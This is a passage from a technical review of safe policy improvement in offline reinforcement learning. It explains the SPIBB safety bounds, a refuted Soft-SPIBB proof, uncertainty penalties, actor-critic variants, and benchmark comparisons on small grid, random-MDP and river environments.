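- The 2 inside the logarithm leaves room for errors in the estimated rewards as well as in the transitions.

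The number of steps affects this bound much less than it affects importance sampling, whose error can grow exponentially with episode length. For a fixed V_max, the error term grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − γ). Simão and colleagues add that V_max can be as large as R_max / (1 − γ), in which case the growth is quadratic.

The error term depends on the threshold N∧, not on the smallest count in the data, so one state-action pair with few samples no longer makes the guarantee useless, as it does in the bound for Basic RL. The bound is still very loose, and with N∧ = 10 the error term is far larger than any possible loss.

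### Subtracting the estimated gain

The part of the formula in square brackets is the gain over the baseline that the estimated model predicts. Subtracting this gain from the error term gives the tolerated loss, ζ. If the error term is 0.30 and the predicted gain is 0.20, then ζ is 0.10. If the predicted gain is 0.35, then ζ is −0.05, and the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 0.05.

The predicted gain is never negative, because the baseline belongs to Π_b and the algorithm picks the best policy in that set. Scholl and colleagues omit the gain when they state the theorem, so the stated guarantee is valid but weaker.

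Simão and colleagues explain that raising N∧ has two opposite effects on ζ. It shrinks the error term, but it also allows fewer changes and so reduces the predicted gain. At an infinite N∧ both parts are zero, and the theorem reduces to the trivial claim that the baseline is as good as itself.

Wienhöft and colleagues note that the predicted gain is known only after the algorithm has run, so anyone who wants to compute the necessary N∧ in advance has to assume a gain of zero. According to Engelen and colleagues, users usually choose N∧ and δ by hand instead and then calculate the resulting ζ.

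### How the proof works

In the four-action example, the new policy still takes an uncertain action 30% of the time, and the data contain very little about where each of those actions leads. But the data contain more about the results of mixing these actions in the baseline's proportions, so the estimated model can predict the policy's return.

The choice in each state can be split into two stages. With probability 0.3, one of the uncertain actions follows, in the baseline's proportions, and the learner has no influence. Otherwise, with probability 0.7, the learner chooses freely between actions 1 and 2, which are well observed. A block consists of a freely chosen action and any uncertain actions that follow it before the next free choice. These blocks are options, like those that Guo and colleagues used to shorten long episodes. If the baseline produced the data, every recorded use of a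 well-observed action starts an example of its block, so the data contain at least N∧ examples of each.

The proof then has four steps:

1. Treat each block as a single action. Every policy in Π_b corresponds to a way of choosing blocks, and every way of choosing blocks corresponds to a policy in Π_b. The copying rule is now built into the blocks, so the choice among them is unrestricted. (This also proves convergence, because ordinary policy iteration works for such problems.)
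2. Apply the inequality for estimated distributions to the blocks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the discounted distribution over the states where each block ends is within ε of the truth in total, and its reward is within ε times the largest possible reward. Here ε is the square root in the theorem.
3. Add up the effect of these errors over time. For any policy in Π_b, the return in the estimated model differs from the real return by at most 2εV_max / (1 − γ).
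4. Compare the new policy with the baseline. Both belong to Π_b, so step 3 applies to each of them. At worst, the model overestimates the new policy and underestimates the baseline by this amount, which gives

ρ(π_new, M*) − ρ(π_b, M*) ≥ ρ(π_new, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) − 4εV_max / (1 − γ).

The right-hand side is −ζ. Laroche and colleagues suspect that the factor of 2 in step 3 can be removed, which would halve the error term, but they have not proved it.

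Step 3 covers every policy in Π_b at once, so searching for the best one does not weaken the guarantee. Unlike HCPI, SPIBB can therefore use every episode both to find a policy and to bound its loss.

The blocks also reduce a problem with the approximate algorithm of Petrik and colleagues, which can rate a rare state as good on the basis of two lucky visits. Πb-SPIBB can shift the new policy towards such a state only through an action with at least N∧ observations. If only two of those observations led to the rare state, that state has little influence on the action's estimated value.

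For Π≤b-SPIBB, the proof fails at step 1. A policy that drops action 3 but keeps action 4 does not mix them in the baseline's proportions, and the blocks in the data do not show what happens under the new mixture. The proof also fails if a policy other than the baseline produced the data, because the recorded blocks would contain that policy's uncertain actions instead of the baseline's.

### What the restriction gives up

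Πb-SPIBB is not optimal for its own objective, as Laroche and colleagues acknowledge, because it searches only Π_b and the constraint may also allow policies outside that set. In the four-action example, suppose that ζ is 0.1, that no action can be worth less than 0, and that action 1 is known to be worth 1.0. Moving a probability of 0.05 from action 1 to action 4 could lose at most 0.05, which is within the tolerance, and the estimated gain is 0.10. This change would improve the objective, but Πb-SPIBB cannot raise the probability of action 4 because it has only two observations.

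In other cases, Πb-SPIBB is less strict than the constraint. Suppose patients in one state received 25 different doses, nine patients for each dose, and all 225 survived. With 750 patient states, nine observations per dose are so few that the uncertainty set contains an environment in which all of these doses are fatal. For a small ζ, the constraint would rule out policies that bring more patients into this state. Πb-SPIBB may accept such a policy, because its estimate combines all 225 outcomes under the physicians' usual mixture of doses. The theorem therefore guarantees safety with high probability in the real environment, but not in every environment in the uncertainty set.

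The copying rule depends only on counts, so it also preserves actions with consistently bad results. If physicians gave a certain dose to nine patients in some state and all nine died, Πb-SPIBB with N∧ = 10 continues to give that dose as often as before. Π≤b-SPIBB would drop it if a well-observed dose had a higher estimated value. Galesloot and colleagues stress that SPIBB relies on the baseline being safe, since parts of it remain in use.

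Nadjahi and colleagues object mainly to the sharp threshold, which they think may make the method too conservative. With N∧ = 10, an action with nine observations cannot gain any probability, while an action with ten can receive all the probability that the uncertain actions don't hold. One more patient barely changes the estimate's accuracy but can change the treatment of everyone who reaches that state.

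## Softer limits and penalties for uncertainty

Nadjahi and colleagues replaced the sharp threshold with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, allows some change at every state-action pair, but a change uses more of the budget where data are scarcer. The same change in an action's probability uses only about 5% more of the budget when the action has nine observations than when it has ten.

### A budget for each state

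Soft-SPIBB needs an error function e(s, a) that falls in proportion to 1/√N(s, a). In every state, the new policy has to satisfy

Σ e(s, a) × |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the actions and the user chooses the budget ε. With ε = 0 the policy is the baseline, and with a very large ε it is the same as Basic RL.

The left-hand side measures how much errors in the value estimates can affect the decision in one state. If the estimated value of each action is off by at most e(s, a) times the largest possible return, the error in the new policy's estimated gain in that state is at most ε times the largest possible return.

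Nadjahi and colleagues point out that the hard threshold is a special case of the softer limit. If e is infinite for the uncertain pairs and ε/2 for all others, the limit rules out any change to an uncertain pair. It still allows any change among the other actions, because the absolute changes in probability never add up to more than 2.

The four-action example from the hard-threshold method shows the difference. To keep the numbers simple, let e be 1/√N. (The constant that this leaves out is the same for every pair, so it only rescales ε.)

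| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Observations | 50 | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Estimated value | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Error e | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Soft-SPIBB, ε = 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Soft-SPIBB, ε = 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Moving a probability m from action 1 to action 4 uses m × (0.14 + 0.71) of the budget ε and raises the estimated value by 2m. No other move raises the estimated value as much per unit of budget, so Soft-SPIBB uses the whole budget on this one. At ε = 0.2, it moves a probability of 0.24.

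| | All estimates correct | Action 4 really worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| Πb-SPIBB, N∧ = 10 | 1.24 | 0.94 |
| Soft-SPIBB, ε = 0.1 | 1.40 | 0.74 |
| Soft-SPIBB, ε = 0.2 | 1.63 | 0.62 |
| Basic RL (ε of 0.85 or more) | 3.00 | 0 |

Soft-SPIBB recovers part of the gain that the hard threshold gives up, but it can perform worse than the baseline. If action 4 is worth either 3.0 or 0, Soft-SPIBB with a budget of 0.2 has a higher average than Πb-SPIBB when the chance of 3.0 is above about 45%, and a lower average than the baseline when that chance is below one third.

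Nadjahi and colleagues offer two ways to find the policy. Exact-Soft-SPIBB solves a linear program in each state at every round of policy iteration. Approx-Soft-SPIBB is much faster. It takes probability from the action with the lowest estimated value and gives it to the action with the largest gain per unit of its own error. It repeats this with the next-worst action until the budget runs out. In the example, it starts by moving probability from action 3 to action 2, whose probability the exact solution doesn't change. In their tests, the two versions performed about equally well, and the approximate one took only about twice as long as Basic RL. It could in principle cycle forever between policies, so they accept a new policy in a state only if its estimated value there is no lower than the old one's.

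### The failed proof

The original paper claimed that Soft-SPIBB was provably safe. The proof has to limit the error in a policy's estimated value, which comes partly from the present step and partly from the steps that follow. Nadjahi and colleagues therefore assumed that uncertainty does not grow too fast along a trajectory. Formally, there has to be a constant κ < 1/γ such that, for every state-action pair,

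Σ e(s′, a′) π_b(a′ | s′) T(s′ | s, a) ≤ κ e(s, a),

where the sum runs over all next states and next actions. The left-hand side is the average uncertainty one step later, if the baseline chooses the next action. Under this assumption, the errors along a trajectory add up to at most a multiple of

e(s, a) × (1 + γκ + (γκ)² + …),

plus a term for the change of policy. The series has a finite sum only if γκ is below 1, hence the limit on κ.

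Scholl and colleagues showed that the assumption fails in a very simple environment. Its starting state has a single action, which leads with equal probability to each of n end states.

1. If the data contain N visits to the starting state, its uncertainty is proportional to 1/√N.
2. The end states share these N visits, so each has N/n on average. With equal shares, the uncertainty of each is proportional to √(n/N), which is √n times that of the starting state.
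3. Unequal shares only raise the average uncertainty of the end states, because the rarely visited ones add more than the common ones take away.
4. The assumption therefore fails whenever √n is greater than 1/γ.

For γ = 0.95, the limit 1/γ is 1.05, and two end states give a factor of 1.41, which exceeds it. Two end states are enough to exceed the limit for any γ above about 0.71. More data does not help, because it shrinks both uncertainties in the same proportion.

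Scholl and colleagues note that the same thing can happen outside this example, wherever one state-action pair is the only way into many others. They also checked the assumption on the Random MDPs benchmark, which Nadjahi and colleagues had used. For values of γ above 0.6, they found no baseline and dataset for which the assumption held at every state-action pair, and the benchmark uses γ = 0.95.

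The guarantee would have been weak even if the assumption had held. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.95, the part of the bound that depends on the budget is 15,600 × ε × V_max. No policy can lose more than 2V_max, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00013. Nadjahi and colleagues set ε to 2 in their main comparison.

Soft-SPIBB did better than the hard threshold in the original tests, both on average and in the worst runs. The refutation doesn't change those results or show that Soft-SPIBB is unsafe in practice. But other researchers had also relied on the proof. Simão and colleagues repeated the safety claim in 2019, before the refutation. In 2026, Galesloot and colleagues still described SPIBB in its original form, with the hard count threshold.

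### Requiring an estimated advantage

Nadjahi and colleagues proved a second theorem without the assumption about growing uncertainty. It requires the new policy to be *advantageous*, meaning that in every state its choice of action has at least as high an estimated value as the baseline's, if the baseline chooses all later actions. They considered this requirement too conservative, and their main algorithms do not enforce it.

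Scholl and colleagues built their repair, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, on this theorem, after correcting an error in it. The original proof applied Hoeffding's inequality, which concerns averages of independent observations, to values computed from the estimated model. Those values are not such averages. The corrected version uses Q̂_D(s, a), the average of the returns actually recorded after action a in state s. The policy has to stay within its budget and also satisfy, in every state,

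Σ Q̂_D(s, a) π(a | s) ≥ Σ Q̂_D(s, a) π_b(a | s).

With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected return from any state is then no more than

εG_max / (1 − γ)

below the baseline's, where G_max is the largest absolute value of a return. The proof writes the difference between the two policies as a discounted sum over the states that the new policy visits. In each state, the estimated part of the difference is at least zero because the policy is advantageous, and the budget limits the error to εG_max. Adding this up over time gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

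Because the method estimates returns directly, its error function also loses the term 2^|S|:

e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) × log( 2 |S| |A| / δ ) ).

For the sepsis problem with δ = 0.05, this is about √(27/N), compared with √(1065/N) for errors in the transition probabilities. The theorem requires the recorded returns for each pair to be independent. Returns that start a few steps apart in one long record share most of their rewards, so they are not independent.

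The requirement also rules out some improvements. Suppose a drug helps only if physicians reduce fluids the next day, and at present they rarely do, so the recorded returns after giving the drug are poor. Soft-SPIBB evaluates the drug together with the policy's own later choices, so it can learn to make both changes. Adv-Soft-SPIBB can give the drug more often only if other changes in the same state make up for the drug's poor returns.

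Nadjahi and colleagues had already tested a version that stops after one round of policy iteration, which makes the policy advantageous in the estimated model. It was no safer than the full method and did worse on large datasets. The approximate form of Adv-Soft-SPIBB, by contrast, came close to the original in tests by Scholl and colleagues. Their settings carry no guarantee, however, because δ was 1. In the 50-state benchmark, they also used a budget of 2, which allows a complete switch between two actions with just 12 observations each.

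*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) combines the two conditions for problems with several reward functions. It builds on Soft-SPIBB because that method performed better in tests, and it requires the policy to have a non-negative estimated advantage over the baseline on each objective separately. A gain on one objective therefore cannot offset an estimated loss on another.

### Charging only for increases

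The hard-threshold method has an unproved variant that may lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. Scholl and colleagues carried this idea over to the budget. Their Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB replaces the constraint with

Σ e(s, a) × max{0, π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)} ≤ ε,

so that only increases in probability use up the budget. In the four-action example with ε = 0.2, the best policy under this constraint drops action 3 altogether and raises action 4 to 0.38. Its value is 1.83 if all the estimates are correct, compared with 1.63 for Soft-SPIBB. But if action 4 is worth 0 and action 3 is really worth 3.0, it scores only 0.68, while Soft-SPIBB scores 1.12 and the baseline 1.36.

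This version has no safety proof, but it had the best mean performance and 1%-CVaR of the SPIBB family in both benchmarks that Scholl and colleagues ran. Its best budget was half that of Soft-SPIBB, as expected when reductions don't count against the budget.

### Lowering the value of uncertain actions

All the SPIBB-family methods so far are restricting methods, which use uncertainty to limit the set of policies. Scholl and colleagues contrast them with penalising methods, which use uncertainty to lower the estimated values and then search among all policies. In policy iteration, a restriction usually changes the step that picks the actions, and a penalty changes the step that evaluates them.

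**Reward-adjusted MDPs.** Petrik and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty from every reward:

R̃(s, a) = R(s, a) − (γR_max / (1 − γ)) × e(s, a).

No state can be worth more than R_max / (1 − γ), so the penalty is the most that an error of e(s, a) in the transition probabilities can lower the expected return. If the errors stay within their limits, every policy's return in the adjusted model is at most its true return. The adjusted problem is an ordinary MDP, so it is easier to solve than a robust one. It is also more cautious than the robust problem, because a policy's adjusted return is never above its lowest return in the uncertainty set. The penalty is as large as it would be if every error could divert the process from the best conceivable state, even if no such state exists. Petrik and colleagues kept the result safe by returning the baseline policy whenever the new one failed an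 acceptance test, and they found that the method could be extremely conservative.

Laroche and colleagues turned the size of the penalty into a setting, κ:

R̃(s, a) = R̂(s, a) − κ / √N(s, a).

This κ is unrelated to the constant in the Soft-SPIBB proof. On their 25-state grid, the theory required a κ of about 100, although an episode can earn at most 1. The value that worked was 0.003. At 0.002 or less, the method behaved like Basic RL, and at 0.004 or more, it avoided the goal. The acceptance test failed every time, so they reported results without it, and the original guarantee no longer applied.

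These figures do not fit the formula as printed. With γ = 0.95, penalties of at most 0.004 per step add up to no more than 0.08 for a policy that keeps to recorded actions. That is too little to outweigh a goal that earns the baseline 0.4, so the code probably applied a further factor. Settings also differ widely between studies of the Random MDPs benchmark. Nadjahi and colleagues found that the method stopped pursuing the goal once κ was 0.0035 or more, while Scholl and colleagues got their best results with 0.05. Soft-SPIBB was easier to tune and worked well with ε between 0.5 and 2.

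**DUIPI.** The count alone does not show how noisy an action is. A dose that always has the same effect needs fewer observations than one with unpredictable effects, but the adjusted reward treats them alike. DUIPI (Diagonal Approximation of Uncertainty Incorporating Policy Iteration), which Schneegass, Hans and Udluft published in 2010, estimates the variance of each value and uses

Q_u(s, a) = Q(s, a) − ξ × √Var(Q(s, a)).

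The diagonal method computes the variance of the value Q along with Q itself, step by step. According to Scholl and colleagues, this variance combines the uncertainty in the transition probabilities, the rewards and the values of the next states, each multiplied by the square of its influence on Q. The method is called diagonal because it ignores correlations between these errors, which makes it much faster.

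Adding variances leads to a milder penalty over long sequences than adding standard deviations. If 100 steps each contribute an independent error with standard deviation σ, and discounting is negligible, the total error has a standard deviation of 10σ, whereas a method that subtracts σ from every reward subtracts 100σ in total.

If the values were normally distributed and the variances correct, ξ = 2.33 would give a lower limit that holds with 99% probability. In tests by Scholl and colleagues, the best settings of ξ were 0.1 and 0.5, which correspond to only 54% and 69%. DUIPI starts from a prior belief about the transitions, so it produces estimates even for actions that never occur in the data, and it sometimes chose these actions, which is dangerous. Scholl and colleagues improved the results considerably by setting the probability of such actions to zero wherever possible.

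**R-MIN.** R-MAX, an older method for learners that can experiment, gives every rarely tried pair the highest possible value so that the learner will try it. Scholl and colleagues reversed this in R-MIN, which assigns the lowest possible value, R_min / (1 − γ), to every pair with N∧ observations or fewer. It does so at each round of evaluation, so the low value also affects pairs that lead to them.

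The effect can be large. If rewards can be as low as −1 and γ is 0.95, the lowest possible value is −20. A 5% chance of reaching a state where every action is uncertain then contributes about −0.95 to an action's value. This may be why the best threshold for R-MIN was only 3, while the hard-threshold SPIBB methods did best with 7 or 10.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a graded penalty with a flat one. It subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty in regions that the data cover, and the largest possible value, V_max, everywhere else. If the penalties are at least as large as the errors, the resulting policy's loss relative to the optimal policy is at most twice the total penalty that the optimal policy would collect. This is the many-step form of the earlier result that a pessimistic choice loses at most twice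 the error bar on the best option.

### How a penalty can lead away from the baseline

A penalty changes which action looks best, but the method then still puts its whole weight on that action if it chooses greedily. In the four-action example, subtracting κ/√N from the estimated values has the following effect:

| κ | Chosen action | Value if all estimates are correct | Value if action 4 is worth 0 |
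|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.4 | 4 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 3.4 to 4.9 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Above 4.9 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With a κ between 3.4 and 4.9, the penalty does better than Πb-SPIBB's 0.94 when action 4 is worthless, because it also drops action 3, which a strict restriction has to keep. Being able to drop the baseline's bad actions helps explain why penalising methods had higher mean performance in the tests by Scholl and colleagues, while restricting methods had better 1%-CVaR. But a κ above 4.9 selects action 1 over action 2 only because action 1 has more observations. If all the estimates are correct, action 1 is worth less than the baseline's 1.16.

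Over several steps the loss can be larger. Suppose physicians have treated 200 patients in some state. They ended treatment for 100, with an average return of 0.2, and continued it for the other 100. They then gave each of 25 different doses to four of the patients who continued. Every dose has an average return of 0.6. Assume all these figures are exactly right, discounting is negligible and κ = 1.

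- Ending treatment has a penalty of 1/√100 = 0.1, so its adjusted value is 0.1.
- Continuing has the same penalty of 0.1, and each dose has a further penalty of 1/√4 = 0.5. The adjusted value is 0.

The penalising method ends treatment for everyone and earns 0.2, half the baseline's 0.4, although no estimate was wrong. It evaluates each dose using only the four patients who received it, and does not account for how well all 100 patients together did under the usual mixture. Πb-SPIBB with N∧ = 10 copies that mixture, finds that continuing is worth 0.6, and continues treatment for everyone.

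A short inequality shows why this happens. Let p(π) be the total penalty that policy π can expect to collect in the estimated model M̂. A penalising method guarantees only that

ρ(π, M̂) − p(π) ≥ ρ(π_b, M̂) − p(π_b),

so the new policy's estimated return may be below the baseline's by as much as p(π_b) − p(π). In the example this is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, and the actual loss is 0.2. A baseline that often enters poorly documented situations collects a large penalty, and the method can escape it by moving to states that are familiar and bad. The grid experiment with a high κ ended in this way.

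A restricting method does not change the estimated values and always permits the baseline, so its policy never has a lower estimated return than the baseline. Uncertainty alone cannot lead the policy into a poor state, though errors in the estimates still can.

### Caution in the policy or in the value estimate

The choice between restricting and penalising also arises in methods based on neural networks. These methods usually train two networks, a *critic*, which estimates the value of each action, and an *actor*, which is the policy. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* describes both options. One penalises the actor for leaving the recorded behaviour, which is close to a restriction. The other changes the critic's training to discourage actions without support in the data, which is a form of penalising.

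TD3+BC, a widely used method of the first kind, trains the actor to maximise

α × (estimated value) − (mean squared distance from the recorded actions).

A small α keeps the policy close to the data and may miss improvements, while a large α lets it exploit the critic's mistakes. Unlike the budget in Soft-SPIBB, α does not depend on how many observations support a change, so the pull towards the data is no weaker in well-documented states. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* also proves that, for a fixed critic, the distance term pulls the policy towards the average recorded action in each state. If half the physicians gave a dose of 2 and the other half gave 8, the term pulls the policy towards 5, a dose no patient received.

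Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating unfamiliar actions by training the critic only on actions in the dataset. The actor then imitates those actions, giving more weight to the better ones. The weight is e^(hA), where A is the action's estimated advantage over the average in that state and h sets how strongly the policy favours actions with higher advantages. With h = 1, an action with an advantage of 2 counts about seven times as much as an average one.

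The 2026 study tests whether several small, cautious steps work better than a single large one. It trains a chain of actors, the first anchored to the recorded actions and each later one to the actor before it. The setting T (α/2 for TD3+BC) is the nominal total step size, which the chain splits equally among its actors. The scores below are averages over nine simulated robot-control datasets, with four training runs per setting. A score of 100 is roughly expert level.

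| Total step T | TD3+BC (one actor) | Chain of four actors |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

The chain tolerates a much wider range of settings, which matters when there is no simulator for tuning, but the reason is less clear. The critic learns from the first actor's choices, and in a chain of four that actor takes only a quarter of the total step, so the value estimates rely less on unfamiliar actions. In a control experiment, every later actor was anchored to the first one instead of to its predecessor, and the average score hardly changed (re-anchoring made it 0.73 points lower). More cautious training of the critic may therefore account for much of the gain. With IQL's critic, which does not depend on the actor, longer chains helped on some tasks but collapsed on others where a single actor did well.

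The ranges of T in the table come from the results themselves, so they may make the chain look better than it is. Because each task has only one dataset, the low scores reflect bad settings and training runs and cannot show how often an unlucky dataset would produce a harmful policy. The paper's bound on improvement subtracts twice the critic's error, which is unknown for a trained network.

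## Experiments in small environments

Studies that measure rare failures need thousands of simulated datasets, so they use environments with few states. Most of the direct evidence on whether caution can improve both average and worst-case performance comes from three such studies, two from 2019 and one from 2022. A 2026 study tested what happens when the learner is also given the set of dangerous states.

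### A grid with 25 squares

Laroche and colleagues started with a five-by-five grid. The learner begins in the bottom left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top right. It can try to move up, down, left or right. Each action moves it in the intended direction with probability 0.75, in the opposite direction with probability 0.05, and to each side with probability 0.10. With γ = 0.95, the reward loses 5% of its value with every step. The optimal return is 0.6, equivalent to arriving in about 10 steps, and the baseline's return is 0.4, equivalent to about 18 steps.

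The datasets ranged from 10 to 10,000 episodes. For each size, the researchers drew 100,000 datasets and ran every method on all of them, using the best settings they had found for each method.

| Method | Mean performance | 1%-CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Π≤b-SPIBB | Joint highest | Above the baseline |
| Reward-adjusted MDP (κ = 0.003) | Joint highest | Below the baseline on small datasets |
| Πb-SPIBB | Close behind | Slightly lower than for Π≤b-SPIBB |
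| HCPI (δ = 0.9) | Slightly above Basic RL on large datasets | Nearly safe |
| Basic RL | Above the baseline, far from optimal | Very low, at times even on very large datasets |
| Max-min robust policy | Below Basic RL | Too low to appear on the graph |

On this grid, both SPIBB methods did better than Basic RL on average and in the worst runs. The reward-adjusted MDP, which subtracts a penalty for rarely tried actions, did equally well on average, but on small datasets some of its policies were catastrophic.

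Basic RL's mean performance sometimes fell as the amount of data grew. Laroche and colleagues attribute its failures to actions that the baseline hardly ever takes, which may appear only once or twice even in a large dataset. This can also explain why more data sometimes made the results worse. For example, if the baseline visits a state once per episode and takes a certain action there once in every 1,000 visits, a dataset of 10 episodes will probably not contain that action, but a dataset of 1,000 episodes may contain it once or twice.

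| Episodes | Chance that the data contain one or two examples of the action |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% |

With no examples of the action, Basic RL avoids it, because the researchers gave unseen actions the lowest possible value. With ten examples, it can roughly estimate what the action does. The risk is greatest with only a few examples, when one or two lucky results can make a bad action look like the best one.

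A second experiment on the same grid supports this explanation. A policy that chose actions at random collected the data, so no action was rare, and Basic RL's mean rose steadily. Basic RL was safe from 100 episodes onwards, and the reward penalty no longer improved on it. Both SPIBB methods still did clearly better than the others, although their safety theorem does not cover data from a different policy. But they were not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and there were no more than 20 episodes.

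Some settings traded average performance against worst-case performance. HCPI, which adopts a new policy only if a lower bound on its return is high enough, had its best mean performance at δ = 1. At that setting the bound has zero confidence, and HCPI was very unsafe on small datasets. SPIBB was less sensitive to its threshold. Raising the threshold to 20 made SPIBB more cautious, but its policies were still close to optimal on large datasets.

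### Good and bad baselines

A single grid with a single baseline cannot show how widely these results apply, so Laroche and colleagues generated a new environment for each of the 100,000 runs in their Random MDPs benchmark. Each environment has 50 states, with four actions in each state, and each action can lead to four different states. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, which is the state that takes longest to reach from the start. The optimal return averages about 0.6.

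The benchmark also varies the quality of the baseline. A number η between 0.1 and 0.9 fixes the baseline's return:

ρ(π_b) = η × (optimal return) + (1 − η) × (return of a policy that acts at random)

With a poor baseline (η = 0.1), Basic RL and the reward-adjusted MDP had the best results on both the mean and the 1%-CVaR. The SPIBB methods were too cautious on small datasets but caught up on larger ones. With a strong baseline (η = 0.9), Π≤b-SPIBB had the highest mean, followed by the reward-adjusted MDP, Πb-SPIBB and, not far behind, Basic RL. In the worst 1% of runs, only the SPIBB methods counted as safe.

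To illustrate the reversal, suppose acting at random has a return of 0.20, the optimal return is 0.60, and a method learns a mediocre policy with a return of 0.50.

| | η = 0.1 | η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the baseline | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Gain or loss from the new policy | +0.26 | −0.06 |
| Normalised performance | 0.72 | −1.5 |

Almost any sensible policy improves on the poor baseline, so copying that baseline lowers return and provides very little protection. The same policy would be a serious failure compared with the strong baseline. Caution therefore raised both worst-case and average performance when the baseline was good, and lowered both on small datasets when it was bad. An organisation can't calculate its own η because it doesn't know the optimal return.

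"Safe" here includes normalised scores of about −0.5, which in the example would be a loss of only 0.02 in return. Laroche and colleagues say the safety theorem predicts such losses, but this is a weak defence. At the threshold they used and δ = 0.05, the theorem's error term is over 200, while no return in these environments can exceed 1. The theorem also doesn't cover Π≤b-SPIBB, the method with the best results.

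Tests of other thresholds at η = 0.9 provide better evidence. Π≤b-SPIBB was slightly unsafe when the threshold was very low. Higher thresholds eliminated the losses, and for some combinations of threshold and dataset size, even the average of the worst 1% of runs was above the baseline. The reward-adjusted MDP was unsafe over a wide range of conditions, mainly with strong baselines or small datasets.

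### A closer goal that the baseline ignores

Nadjahi and colleagues used the same generator in 2019 to test Soft-SPIBB, which replaces the count threshold with a budget for changes to the policy. But after building the baseline, they added a second goal, also with a reward of 1, at a randomly chosen state. The original goal is the hardest state to reach, so the new one is easier. The baseline still heads for the original goal and reaches the new one only by chance.

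At η = 0.9, Basic RL and the reward-adjusted MDP had the highest means but were unsafe, while the SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB methods were safe with lower means. Basic RL had finished behind both SPIBB methods in the earlier tests with an equally strong baseline, so the extra goal is the most likely reason it ranked higher here.

This change greatly increases what a bold method can gain. In the earlier example, a baseline with a return of 0.56 was only 0.04 short of the optimum. If the new goal raises the optimal return to 0.75 and the baseline's to 0.60, the gap is 0.15. Failures also look smaller on the normalised scale, where a loss of 0.06 now scores −0.4 instead of −1.5. A baseline that is nearly optimal for its intended goal can still miss a better one, and in that case caution lowers average return.

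Soft-SPIBB's lead over SPIBB on both measures also comes from these altered environments. The exact version had a slightly higher mean than the approximate one but did slightly worse in its bad runs. On the 0.1%-CVaR, the average over the worst 100 of 100,000 runs, approximate Soft-SPIBB with a budget of 2 fell slightly below the baseline only at η = 0.9 with fewer than 20 episodes. But Nadjahi and colleagues had added the second goal to show that Soft-SPIBB is less conservative than SPIBB while still being safe, so the benchmark suits a method that departs further from the baseline. The size of its advantage without that goal is less certain.

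They also searched for the best SPIBB threshold in the original environments, without the second goal, and found that the mean improved as safety decreased. They chose N∧ = 10 as the best compromise. Lowering the threshold below 10 must eventually reduce the mean, because at zero SPIBB becomes Basic RL, which Laroche and colleagues found had a lower mean than SPIBB with a threshold of 10. In these environments, raising the threshold from zero to a moderate value improves both safety and the mean, while raising it further improves safety but lowers the mean.

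### A boat above a waterfall

Scholl and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 with more methods and a second benchmark. They ran 10,000 trials of each method, so their 1%-CVaR is the average of the worst 100 runs. Their version of Random MDPs has an extra goal that the baseline ignores, and they set η to 0.9.

In the second benchmark, Wet Chicken, a boat moves on a five-by-five grid that represents a river with a waterfall at one end. The boat's position is (x, y), where x runs from 0 at the far end to 4 at the edge of the waterfall, and y runs from 0 to 4 across the river. The reward per step rises to 4 at the edge, but a boat that goes over the waterfall returns to (0, 0). At each step, the current carries the boat 0.6y squares towards the waterfall, and turbulence moves it by a random amount of up to 3.5 − 0.6y squares in either direction. The boat can drift, hold (which moves it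 back one square), paddle back (two squares), or steer left or right.

The baseline heads for the middle of the river, at (2, 2), and paddles back when it gets there. It takes a random action 10% of the time. Its return is 29.8, compared with 20.7 for a random policy and 43.1 for the optimal policy. This puts it about 41% of the way from random to optimal, which leaves much more room for improvement than a baseline at η = 0.9. The researchers designed it from common-sense reasoning about the river, without using the optimal policy.

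In the middle of the river, the current is 1.2 and the turbulence at most 2.3. If the boat paddles back, its average next position is about 1.3. If it holds, the average is about 2.2, and it has almost no chance of going over the waterfall on that step, though 22% of the time it lands on the last square before it. The baseline holds in this state only 2% of the time. With the researchers' SPIBB threshold of 7, the data would have to include about 400 visits to the middle square before SPIBB could make the boat hold more often.

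| | Random MDPs | Wet Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | Penalising methods | Reward-adjusted MDP |
| Highest 1%-CVaR, little data | Restricting methods | Restricting methods |
| Highest 1%-CVaR, much data | DUIPI (a penalising method) | Restricting methods |

DUIPI, which subtracts a multiple of each value's estimated standard deviation, did much worse on Wet Chicken. Scholl and colleagues think it had trouble estimating the variance there. The noise on the river differs from square to square, which makes Wet Chicken a harder test of such estimates than Random MDPs.

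Within the SPIBB family, the methods with the highest average performance also had the best worst-case performance. The version of Soft-SPIBB that constrains only increases in probability ranked first on both measures, and the two original SPIBB methods ranked last.

Several cautious methods had higher mean performance than Basic RL. Scholl and colleagues call this perhaps surprising, since these methods are designed for safety, and suggest that accounting for uncertainty also improves average performance. In the worst 1% of runs on Wet Chicken, Basic RL performed so poorly that its results did not fit on the graph.

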